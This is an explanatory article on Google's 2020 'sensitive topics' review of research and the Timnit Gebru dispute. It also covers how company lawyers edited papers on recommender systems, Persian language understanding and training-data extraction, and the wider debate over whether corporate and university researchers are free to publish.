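# Google's "sensitive topics" research review and the debate over academic freedom in corporate AI labs

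## How Google approved research papers, and the dispute with Timnit Gebru in December 2020

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review, which asked some of its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain listed subjects. Reuters disclosed the review in December of that year and reported that reviewers had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Three weeks earlier, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and studied the harms of AI. Gebru and Google had disagreed over a paper on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Both events fed a debate about whether a company's lab can host critical research on the company's own products.

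Both sides in the Gebru dispute cited Google's ordinary approval process, which applied to every outgoing paper, to support their case.

### Why Google publishes, and who signs off

Google research leaders Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) wrote in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* that sharing basic results widely brought the company useful feedback, educated people it might later hire, and led to collaborations and follow-up work. They counted 13 Google papers in 2003, 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011, and admitted that critics still faulted the company for publishing too little.

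By 2020, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, counted more than 1,000 projects in a year, over 200 of them papers on responsible AI. VentureBeat (2020) called Google the world's largest contributor to AI research conferences and cited a finding that it had hired more professors from US universities between 2004 and 2018 than any other company. Professors who join a company presumably want to keep publishing, which gives the company another reason to let them.

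They also expect academic freedom and peer review. Academic freedom is a scholar's protected right to choose questions and publish findings without the employer's approval of the conclusions. In peer review, outside experts recruited by a journal or conference judge a paper's scientific quality. At AI conferences, these reviewers are volunteers. Axios' *Big Tech's research teams on shaky ground* (2021) observed that corporate research departments also profess independence, but there the ideal can conflict with the company's goals and its pursuit of profit.

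Google stated on its public website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom, according to the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin. Google Research's statement of its research philosophy, *We're driven by unrelenting curiosities*, offers staff the freedom to emphasise particular types of work and to take up important problems unrelated to immediate product needs. This freedom covers the choice of topics, but the statement does not promise that researchers may publish conclusions the company dislikes. On the strict definition, Google's researchers did not have academic freedom even before the dispute, because every paper intended for release outside the company needed its approval. The disagreement was over what the company could properly consider when deciding whether to approve a paper.

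Google approved papers through an internal process called PubApprove. According to The Verge Today (2020), the standard review was meant only to stop researchers from accidentally giving away trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, wrote in a post reproduced by ACS (2020) that reviewers had always checked his submissions for disclosure of sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review" (the part of a paper that covers earlier work). Dean described a broader review in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full. He wrote that the process required two weeks, that papers often needed changes along the way, and that reviewers found some unsuitable for submission.

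Le Roux and Dean may both have been right, because the check seems to have depended on the subject. In the WIRED article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) found that internal deliberations had delayed Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months before its publication in 2016. Managers were unsure whether the company should enter a public discussion of discrimination by software. Mitchell sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers over her own first publication at Google, which was about making smile detection work equally well across races and genders. Google's scrutiny of work on social harms had therefore gone beyond trade secrets well before the sensitive topics review existed. Other Google researchers told Simonite that such friction was not unusual, but that authors could usually work through their managers' objections.

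### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write about it together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other Google colleagues.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that ever larger language models have environmental and financial costs that fall hardest on people unlikely to benefit from them. They also argued that developers train these models on more web text than they can document, and that this text overrepresents prejudiced views. Such a model, which they called a "stochastic parrot", strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, but they wrote that readers take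 its output for the words of someone accountable. They urged researchers to weigh the environmental and financial costs before building a model, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to pursue research that doesn't depend on making models larger.

None of this rested on new experiments. The authors gathered up earlier findings, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road" to Simonite. The subject did touch a product, however. Google had announced in October 2019 that its own large language model, BERT, was at work in its search engine, and the paper mentioned BERT more than a dozen times. (It mentioned GPT-3, the model of the rival company OpenAI, about as often.)

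People well above Gebru knew about the project. She had told the communications department, and in October she described the draft to Dean, who replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". According to Vice, she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and had approval the next day. Colleagues who later defended her said, as VentureBeat reported, that a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered PubApprove. The September date is hard to reconcile with a collaboration that began only that month. It may refer to approval of the plan for the paper, with formal clearance of the text following in October. Either way, Gebru and her co-authors had permission when they sent it to an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency,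 due to meet in March 2021.

About six weeks after approving the paper in October, Google reversed its decision. Megan Kacholia, the executive Bengio reported to, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members. The deadline was 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru remembered it, Kacholia said that product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

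Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru's notes from the call, which she shared with Simonite, record no specific edits. The complaints were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had engineered all of its own uses of the technology to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. The next day Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking for confirmation that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove its Google affiliations.

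On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team could manage. Android Central's *Google's latest AI ethics controversy is a product of its own hubris* lists slightly different conditions: the names of those who had called for the retraction, meetings with the Ethical AI team, and a clear statement of what research Google considered acceptable.

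The same day, Gebru emailed an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and described how managers had handled the paper. She also urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, in her view, nobody was held accountable for the results. Kacholia replied to Gebru's conditions on the night of 2 December, writing that Google would not meet them and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She cited the mailing-list email as a further reason, saying parts of it were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

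The paper was still published after the conference's reviewers accepted it. It carries four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell. In the acknowledgments, Bender and colleagues explain that seven people did the work but that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". Bender (2021) credited the other three, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all from Google, in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September.

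### Two accounts of the same weeks

Dean gave Google's version in his email to staff on the morning of 3 December. Gebru's colleagues answered it on 7 December in an open letter published through Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that had organised a worldwide walkout in 2018. The two accounts differed on the deadline, the quality of the paper, the feedback and how her employment had ended.

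Dean wrote that the paper was shared only a day before its deadline, when the company required two weeks' notice, and that it was approved and submitted without waiting for reviewers. The dates in Vice confirm the one-day interval. Gebru's colleagues replied that this was normal. Citing internal data, they said that close to half of papers came in with a day's notice or less and that 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline. These figures come from one side of the dispute. If they are right, Google seldom enforced the two-week rule, so breaking it cannot by itself explain why managers went back to this paper after approving it. Le Roux made the point more sharply in public, writing that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when and on whom to enforce them.

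Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental cost of large models without covering later work on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it. These are real criticisms that a peer reviewer might make. But reviewers normally ask for missing citations, and Gebru's colleagues pointed out that the authors still had more than a month before the final text was due. The printed version does discuss techniques for shrinking models and tools for measuring their energy use. Dean may still have been right about the draft, since the authors were working on the text as late as January 2021 (a footnote gives 21 January as the date they consulted a web page). But the printed version suggests that they could have filled at least the gap on efficiency.

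Dean wrote that the authors "were given feedback about why" the paper had failed, while Gebru's colleagues wrote that the leadership gave no written feedback and no chance to discuss the objections or revise. If Simonite's reconstruction is accurate, both statements can be literally true, because a manager read Gebru the criticisms from a document that the manager had not written and she could not keep. Google later told Simonite that managers had held back partly because they feared Gebru would circulate their comments inside the company. That may well be true, but holding back left the authors unable to answer their critics or even know who they were, which is hard to reconcile with Dean's description of the review as part of Google's "regular process". Dean did accept responsibility for the decision, together with Kacholia. When Simonite wrote in June 2021, it was still unclear who had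 first objected and on what grounds.

Gebru and Google disagreed about whether she had resigned. Dean wrote that she had set conditions and said she would leave and work on an end date unless Google met them, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said that Google had fired her. She wrote that she had asked for conditions, and according to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had wanted to negotiate a last date after her vacation. Vice reported that Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation.

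Android Central, which was otherwise critical of Google, thought the company had a right to treat a list of demands as a resignation letter. Vice said that under California law, an employer that immediately dismisses a worker who has given a future leaving date has fired that worker. The rule does not fit this case exactly, because Gebru had named no date. But she made a conditional offer to leave later and Google ended her employment at once, and Kacholia conceded in her sentence about "faster" that the timing was the company's choice. "Fired" therefore seems the better word, though Google still maintained in June 2021 that she had resigned.

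### The open letters

The protest had begun before the rebuttal of 7 December. The day after Gebru's departure, Google Walkout for Real Change published a petition supporting her that accused the company of "unprecedented research censorship". Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that by mid-morning in California on Friday 4 December, the petition had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google employees. By Monday, VentureBeat counted 1,600 Google employees among the signatories, and some outside academics were starting to refuse to review Google's papers. Two weeks after Gebru left, the remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

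Nearly 2,700 Google employees eventually signed the petition, along with about 4,300 supporters from universities, industry and civil society. They asked Google to explain publicly how it had reached its decision on the paper, and to strengthen its commitment to research integrity, starting with the promises in its published research philosophy.

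## The "sensitive topics" review, June 2020 to 2021

On 23 December 2020, sixteen days after Gebru's colleagues published their rebuttal, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) disclosed the sensitive topics review. Insurance Journal carried the report in full as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). The report described a written policy and changes to three other papers, while the public argument until then had been about one paper and one researcher.

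### How the review worked

Three current employees told Reuters that the policy began in June 2020. On internal web pages, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain topics. This consultation came much earlier than PubApprove, which reviewed papers that were ready to be shared outside the company. Eight current and former employees said the new process added a round of scrutiny to the usual check for things like trade secrets.

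According to one of the pages, the review was needed because advancing technology and the company's increasingly complex surroundings meant that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Any company would want to know about a legal problem before publishing, but reputation is a more awkward ground for reviewing research, because a correct finding can hurt it as much as a mistaken one. None of the four grounds concerns whether the research is correct, which peer reviewers are supposed to judge.

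The policy listed dozens of subjects, of which Insurance Journal printed fewer than twenty. One was the study of Google's own services for bias. Others were face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers people's feelings or opinions), the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation, and systems that recommend or personalise web content. The list also included China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data and self-driving vehicles.

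Google did not forbid research on any of these topics. A large company might reasonably want warning of a political row over many of them, but the entry on Google's own services is harder to defend on those grounds. Judging by the published part of the list, a Google researcher studying bias in a competitor's product had to consult the lawyers and publicists only if the study touched another listed topic, such as face analysis.

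The evidence behind the report was uneven. The reporters cited the internal web pages, had seen a draft of one of the three papers, and had the internal correspondence about it read to them. For the drafts of the other two, they relied on unnamed people. Google declined to comment. Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, who spoke of censorship, said they believed the company was starting to interfere with important studies of the harms of technology.

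Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. It might have, since it discussed bias in a kind of model Google used in its search engine. But large language models are not among the published examples of sensitive topics, and Dean had described the check on her paper as part of the "regular process".

Insiders described to reporters at least three papers in which Google intervened, a tiny share of the company's yearly output. The count includes only the cases they happened to describe, so the true number could be three or many times that.

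### The recommender paper

Recommender systems select what each person sees on a video site, social network or online shop. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) described how companies had altered these systems to serve values like fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. Shortly before an earlier version of the paper came out in the summer of 2020, a senior Google manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges".

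The changes to the paper suggest that this was more than an editor's request for balance. The draft that Reuters saw raised "concerns" that the technology can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and can lead to "political polarization". The published version, according to Reuters, said instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

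The July 2021 version words that phrase more gently. It describes earlier work as having argued for giving recommender systems extra objectives, such as promoting accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and reducing addiction and polarisation. This only implies that existing systems fall short of those aims. The rest of the text is fairly blunt. Stray and colleagues warn that optimising for time spent in an app could increase addiction, and they associate "the most troubling side effects" with endless feeds and autoplay. If the rest of the 2020 version was just as blunt, the review softened the paper's opening more than its argument.

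The loss of examples seems more serious to me than the change of tone, so to speak, because no careful reader can undo it.

One researcher wrote to the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. The 2021 version discusses Facebook, Twitter, Spotify, Yahoo and Flipboard, but not YouTube. It also mentions Jigsaw's model for detecting "toxicity" without noting that Jigsaw is part of Google. A survey of how large platforms correct their recommender systems is less useful without one of the largest, and the paper does not disclose the omission.

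The 2020 version also did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it, and Reuters could not find out why. The later version names two more authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. Stray and colleagues explain in a footnote that earlier versions left out their names "by determination of their employer". So the company made the decision, as it did a few months later with the Stochastic Parrots paper, but its reason remains unknown.

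### The Google Translate paper

Reuters did not name the second paper, but described it as a December 2020 paper on AI for understanding a foreign language and quoted a phrase about the need to "review and fix inaccurate translations". *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), which appeared that month, contains exactly those words. It presents a set of tests of how well language software understands Persian, and three of its authors worked at Google. It is very probably the paper Reuters described. If so, the presence of Iran on the topic list may explain why such a technical paper attracted attention.

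According to a single source, company reviewers asked for a change to a reference to Google Translate's mistakes, and the authors softened it. The draft wording was never made public, so outsiders can examine only the final wording. Khashabi and colleagues write that they put English sentences through Google Translate to build one of the tests and, in the next sentence, that expert annotators reviewed the output and fixed inaccurate translations. The published text does not directly attribute the errors to Google's product, but most readers would see the connection.

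The paper also kept the figures, reporting that annotators made some correction to about 66.4 percent of the translated texts in that test and about 65.6 percent in another. These figures are far more informative about the quality of the translations than an unflattering adjective would be, so the edit removed little information. The edit is striking because so little prompted it. The researchers had not set out to evaluate Google Translate, and mentioned its errors only to explain how they had prepared their data.

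### "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models"

The third paper had the most important result of the three, and its review is the best documented. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them word for word. Its twelve authors came from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2, partly because the model and the web pages it was trained on were already public.

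They first had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of roughly 200 words each. A model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorised, but also to trivial text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's score for each passage with a second measure, such as a smaller model's score or the passage's compressed file size. A passage that GPT-2 scored as likely and the other measure scored as unlikely was a good candidate for memorised text. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by hand, and OpenAI compared them with the original training data. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reported that 604 contained text copied verbatim. One gave a person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number.

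A Google employee called the paper's internal review a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of these legal risks after the company's reviews, and the paper came out in mid-December 2020.

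On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, the paper's first author and a Google researcher, sent an email of about 1,200 words to hundreds of colleagues. The news agency obtained the email and described it in a second report, which BusinessLIVE published as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. Carlini called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious" and wrote that when a lawyer makes academics replace "worrying" with something that sounds nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". The lawyers had required what he called "negative-to-neutral" swaps, in which "concerns" became "considerations" and "dangers" became "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the finding that the AI had leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

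Google disputed that its lawyers had tried to control the tone. It told the reporters that it had no issue with the paper's topics, but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had therefore edited the text thoroughly.

This explanation fits some of the edits well. "Breach" can have a specific legal meaning, and so can "sensitive", because European privacy law gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data. Whether a model infringes copyright is a legal question, and it was unsettled at the time. Wallace and colleagues wrote that legal scholars disagreed about whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A company lawyer could reasonably tell computer scientists not to state a conclusion on that question.

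Correcting legal errors does not explain the other edits. "Concerns" and "dangers" are ordinary English words, and using them is not a legal error. Neither is naming Google's products. Legal correction may explain part of the deletion of the copyright finding. The authors may have been wrong to write that a leak could infringe copyright, but they had observed the model reproducing text from a copyrighted work. A lawyer interested only in accuracy could have cut the first statement and left the second.

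Liability is a likelier motive for that deletion, though Google did not cite it. The company also trained language models on web text, and a statement by its own scientists that such models leak copyrighted material might help someone suing it. This worry would have been reasonable. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, written after he had announced he was leaving Google, Carlini (2025) reported that lawyers in copyright cases often cited his work, for one side or the other. A legal department has good reason to consider this risk, but doing so protects the company's interests, and a researcher with academic freedom would not have to satisfy that concern.

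In the same essay, Carlini wrote that he had studied memorisation as a privacy and security problem, had not looked for novels or works of art, and had no legal training. This partly supports Google's case, because copyright was a side issue in his research and a paper could leave it out and still make its main contribution.

The published text suggests that the edits were less thorough than the email implies. In the December 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues still place the memorisation of someone's name and phone number at the "worrying end of the spectrum", and they use "sensitive" several times. They also still mention Google technology unflatteringly, writing that Gmail's autocomplete model learned from users' private messages, so extracting unique snippets from it would break confidentiality. Perhaps the authors won some of the arguments in those 100 emails, or the lawyers objected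 only to particular passages.

Copyright, on the other hand, did almost vanish. The paper has no page of Harry Potter and no discussion of European privacy law, and the word "copyright" occurs only in the label and description of a category of extracted text. Carlini and colleagues do still quote one claim from the copyright debate, that a model's copying from any one work is probably "*de minimis*", or too slight to matter, and they present it as the "prevailing wisdom" they mean to refute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had made that claim to the US Patent Office in defence of training on copyrighted works. The paper thus undermines a premise of that defence without mentioning that the dispute was about copyright.

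Google promoted the paper on its research blog on 15 December. The post, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), states the main result plainly and warns that larger models memorise more. It does not mention copyright. Its title uses "considerations", the word the lawyers had preferred to "concerns", although the text still uses "concern" and "sensitive data".

The missing material became public anyway because eight of the twelve authors did not work for Google, and four of them published it on a blog at the University of California, Berkeley. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, the opening of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, it reproduced about the next 240 words before making a mistake. They argued that memorising personal data probably falls short of the "appropriate security" that European law requires. They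 also suggested that a creative-writing program that printed a page of the novel would be a clearer case of copyright infringement than a translation system that produced the same page by accident.

Google's review therefore kept the legal argument out of a paper with Google's name on it, but it did not suppress the central discovery or, in this case, keep the argument out of print. If all twelve authors had been Google employees, none of them could have published the argument elsewhere without the company's approval.

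### What Google changed in 2021

In a December 2020 statement, Dean had already conceded that "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome" and said Google was working to improve its reviews. He went further at a staff meeting in February 2021, apparently on Friday the 19th. The reporters heard an hour-long recording of the meeting, and two sources confirmed the contents. According to BusinessLIVE, Dean told staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director and Cambridge professor who had joined from Uber the previous September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of research critical of itself.

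Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, announced the first practical change, a questionnaire that would assess a project's risks and help its authors through the reviews. Teams were already testing it, and Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. Johnson expected that most papers would need no extra vetting. The change addressed the complaint that nobody knew when the rules applied, but not Carlini's complaint about what the lawyers could demand once they were reviewing a paper.

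Dean said Google wanted research on responsible and ethical AI, including on the environmental costs of technology, but he objected to papers that cited data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. He had criticised Gebru's paper on similar grounds before, and Gebru defended the citation to the reporters. Any peer reviewer could demand accurate figures, and outsiders can check whether the demand is justified. The requests for a positive tone and for "considerations" in place of "concerns" were a different kind of demand, and the report of the meeting does not record Dean defending or withdrawing them.

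The managers were speaking to a department in turmoil. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February for taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its network. Mitchell said she had done this to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. The company had just put Marian Croak, a vice-president and pioneer of internet audio, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms and technology for disabled people.

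Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), published at the end of the year, addresses the matter in half a sentence. It says that after "a prominent researcher left Google", the company updated its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency". It does not describe the new process. Google also counts more than 500 papers on responsible innovation since 2018 and mentions a 2021 publication on the environmental impact of large models. Its researchers could evidently still publish on one of the subjects of the Gebru dispute, but the count does not show what reviewers had asked them to change.

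Any gain in transparency was limited to people inside the company. Google never published the full list of topics, the rules that Ghahramani was to clarify or the questionnaire. It also never disclosed how many papers were reviewed, altered or stopped, or whether lawyers could still require changes of wording. The largest gap concerns research that was never begun, because any researcher who chose a different subject after the consultation left no draft for reporters to examine.

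## The argument over whether a company can host critical research on its own products

Companies edit and refuse papers for many reasons, not all of which amount to censorship. In a report carried by Insurance Journal, Margaret Mitchell said that a company had a serious censorship problem if its researchers were studying something suited to their expertise and it refused publication "on grounds that are not in line with high-quality peer review".

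Her test still lets managers reject a paper for many reasons, such as wrong statistics or ignoring relevant work (Dean's stated complaint about Gebru's paper), but not because the finding embarrasses a product team. The test is a little too strict if read literally. It would stop managers from blocking a paper that reveals a trade secret, since no peer reviewer rejects a paper for that reason, and Google's critics did not object to a check for trade secrets.

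A bigger difficulty is that the company applies the test to itself. Almost every paper leaves something out, so a manager who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a real scientific fault to cite. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know whether the company would have blocked a favorable paper for the same fault, but they don't see the drafts it rejects.

Gebru said in a 2021 talk that once a company starts censoring research, its papers "end up being more like propaganda" (reported by Brown in *Ex-Google researcher*). She also thought that critics who last at a company may do so because they don't challenge anything it finds important.

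An internal review can mislead readers without adding false sentences, so it need not involve the lying that "propaganda" suggests. In a hypothetical case, a company's researchers finish 100 sound studies of its products, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable. Internal review approves 90 percent of the favourable studies and 50 percent of the unfavourable ones. The company then publishes 45 favourable studies and 25 unfavourable ones, so 64 percent of the published work is favourable, compared with 50 percent of all the studies. Peer reviewers would not detect this bias by checking the 70 papers individually, because each paper is sound.

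Readers who knew both pass rates could undo the distortion by dividing 45 by 0.9 and 25 by 0.5. But if the researchers learn what gets through and drop ten of the unfavourable studies before starting them, only 20 unfavourable papers come out and the favourable share rises to 69 percent. Readers can then no longer correct the distortion using the pass rates alone.

Nobody outside Google knows whether its review had a skew of this kind. The company did publish all three papers that Reuters described, so in those cases the review filtered sentences and examples rather than whole papers.

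Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that selective publishing is already common at technology companies. Meta has published findings that Facebook helps people recover from grief and gets voters to the polls. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may well be true, but they know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed or did harm, although the company has presumably tried some. This absence suggests selective publishing but doesn't prove it, because university researchers also tend to leave their failures unpublished. A company's omissions, however, are likely to favor its profits.

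### The employer's case

A company is legally responsible for what its scientists publish, so its lawyers have good reason to read the papers before publication, and it may fairly insist on accuracy.

Google also did not promise its staff the academic freedom of a university. In *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (December 2020), Axios described the Gebru dispute as partly a case of mismatched expectations. It argued that companies should not be surprised when the ethicists they hire find problems, but that those researchers "realistically can't expect" the academic freedom of a university or nonprofit. Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google, told Axios that companies should explain the trade-off before anyone accepts a job. She said that taking a Silicon Valley salary instead of an academic one means giving up intellectual freedom and letting the company use your name for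 publicity and censor your research "arbitrarily".

Critics may also be worth employing even on these terms. Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out that companies build their AI systems with proprietary data and often let only their own employees examine them. In-house ethicists are therefore a key check on how companies use the technology, and sometimes the only one. Even if they can publish only some of their findings, they may still tell the public more than outsiders who have no access.

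But a company's veto over papers is more serious if only insiders can examine its systems, because the company then controls most of what anyone else can learn about them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, told Quartz that relying too heavily on companies to make sense of the harms they produce is "not a good place to find ourselves in".

Yeung's bargain also leaves out the reader. The researcher accepts the company's control in exchange for pay, but the reader never agreed to that control and usually doesn't know about it. A company paper appears at the same conferences as a university paper, in the same format, after the same peer review. The affiliation under the title shows who employs the authors, but not whether lawyers changed the wording or the authors removed mention of a product at a manager's request.

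Simonite noted that independent experts in fields like chemicals and mining are sceptical of researchers whom companies pay to study toxicity or pollution. Company researchers were, however, central to the study of AI's harms.

Some readers began making that allowance after Gebru's departure. At the February 2021 staff meeting, an employee asked Dean about outside researchers who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". According to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report, Dean answered that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI. Publishing more papers would not by itself answer the objection. In the invented example, 64 percent of the results readers saw would still be favourable if the company doubled its output. Papers that plainly hurt the company's interests would be better evidence,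 because a biased review would be most likely to block them.

The employer's case is therefore a stronger answer to objections from Google's staff than to objections from people who read its research. A company can reserve the right to edit its researchers' papers, but it then has little ground for presenting those papers as ordinary science without disclosing that right.

### Whether universities are freer

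Universities are the obvious alternative to company labs, but technology companies also fund a lot of university research. Critics argue that company money, data or staff can steer a research field towards the companies' interests, which they call corporate capture.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how widely technology companies fund academic computer scientists. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. They listed 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. They then widened the search to any financial tie, including company-funded doctoral study, internships and consulting. They looked separately at the 49 professors who had published at least one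 paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Group | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Authors of AI ethics papers (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Axios left out the words "where known" when it reported the first result as more than half of tenure-track professors at the four universities. Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the direct funding of 118 of the 267 professors, or of 16 of the 49 who wrote on ethics. The share of the 49 with direct funding would still be high, at 39 percent, if none of those 16 had taken company money, and would be 71 percent if all of them had.

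However, among professors at the same universities who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58 percent) had received company money directly, the same share as among the ethics authors. The companies seem to have been funding AI research in general, and the study contains no evidence that they sought out AI's critics in particular.

Abdalla and Abdalla's study doesn't show how funding affected research. It counted professors as funded if they had received one award at any point in their careers, and it did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can influence research without bad intent, because people who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. Research on tobacco funding makes that plausible, but they did not test it for AI. They concede that the tobacco analogy is imperfect, and say they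 chose it partly for the gut reaction it provokes. Industry money is also hard for its critics to avoid. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google and drew support from an institute that got about a third of its funding from industry.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how a company can influence research without changing any scientist's mind. From a varied field, it can fund the scientists whose methods and questions already suit it, without interfering in their work. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other scientists' work.

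Readers can't easily correct for this because disclosure is patchy. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its grants or fellowships, but when Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched a large index of publications, they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, since one counts people and the other counts papers. Still, most grant holders publish more than one paper, so one would expect more papers than people. The team also found authors who disclosed company funding and then declared no competing interests.

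Researchers also depend on companies for data. For a large study of Facebook and the 2020 US election, outside academics worked with Meta's researchers, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Most of the evidence in *The Risks of Industry Influence* concerns social media, where companies hold the records of what users see and do. That evidence applies to AI companies to the extent that they also keep their systems and usage data closed.

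In October 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* reported a survey of the coalition's own members, who take no funding from the big technology companies. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72 percent called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work, and 55 percent of respondents said their personal safety was getting worse. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. People who join a coalition that campaigns for access are also more likely than others to have been refused it, so the 72 percent figure shouldn't be generalized to all AI researchers. The survey also can't show whether researchers with company ties get better access or reach conclusions more favorable to the companies.

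Universities face pressure from state governments as well as companies. Ithaka S+R (2026), a higher education research organisation, found that 20 percent of the US academic researchers it surveyed had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies. Gebru also had doubts about academia, citing gatekeeping, harassment and incentives that do not reward long-term work.

Even so, a company has less power over researchers it funds than over those it employs. A funder can turn down a professor's next proposal, but it can't normally order the professor to withdraw a finished paper. Google's lawyers got the copyright argument removed from the memorisation paper, but the Berkeley authors published the argument anyway. The main exception is research that relies on company data, because the terms of access may give the company a say over publication.

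### What outsiders did

A company that wants academic standing needs academics to review its papers, attend its events and accept its money. In the months after Gebru's departure, some of them stopped. VentureBeat reported in December 2020 that computer scientists were refusing to review Google's AI papers until the company changed its stance on her. They risked little because they reviewed as volunteers, but their refusal also affected Google researchers who had signed the petition supporting Gebru.

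In early March 2021 the FAccT conference, where the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared, suspended Google's sponsorship for the year. Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was a programme co-chair, so it was hardly neutral, although one organiser said Gebru had no part in the decision. VentureBeat noted that DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, was also a sponsor. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, stopped accepting sponsorship from Google and urged it to "allow research that is critical of Google's products".

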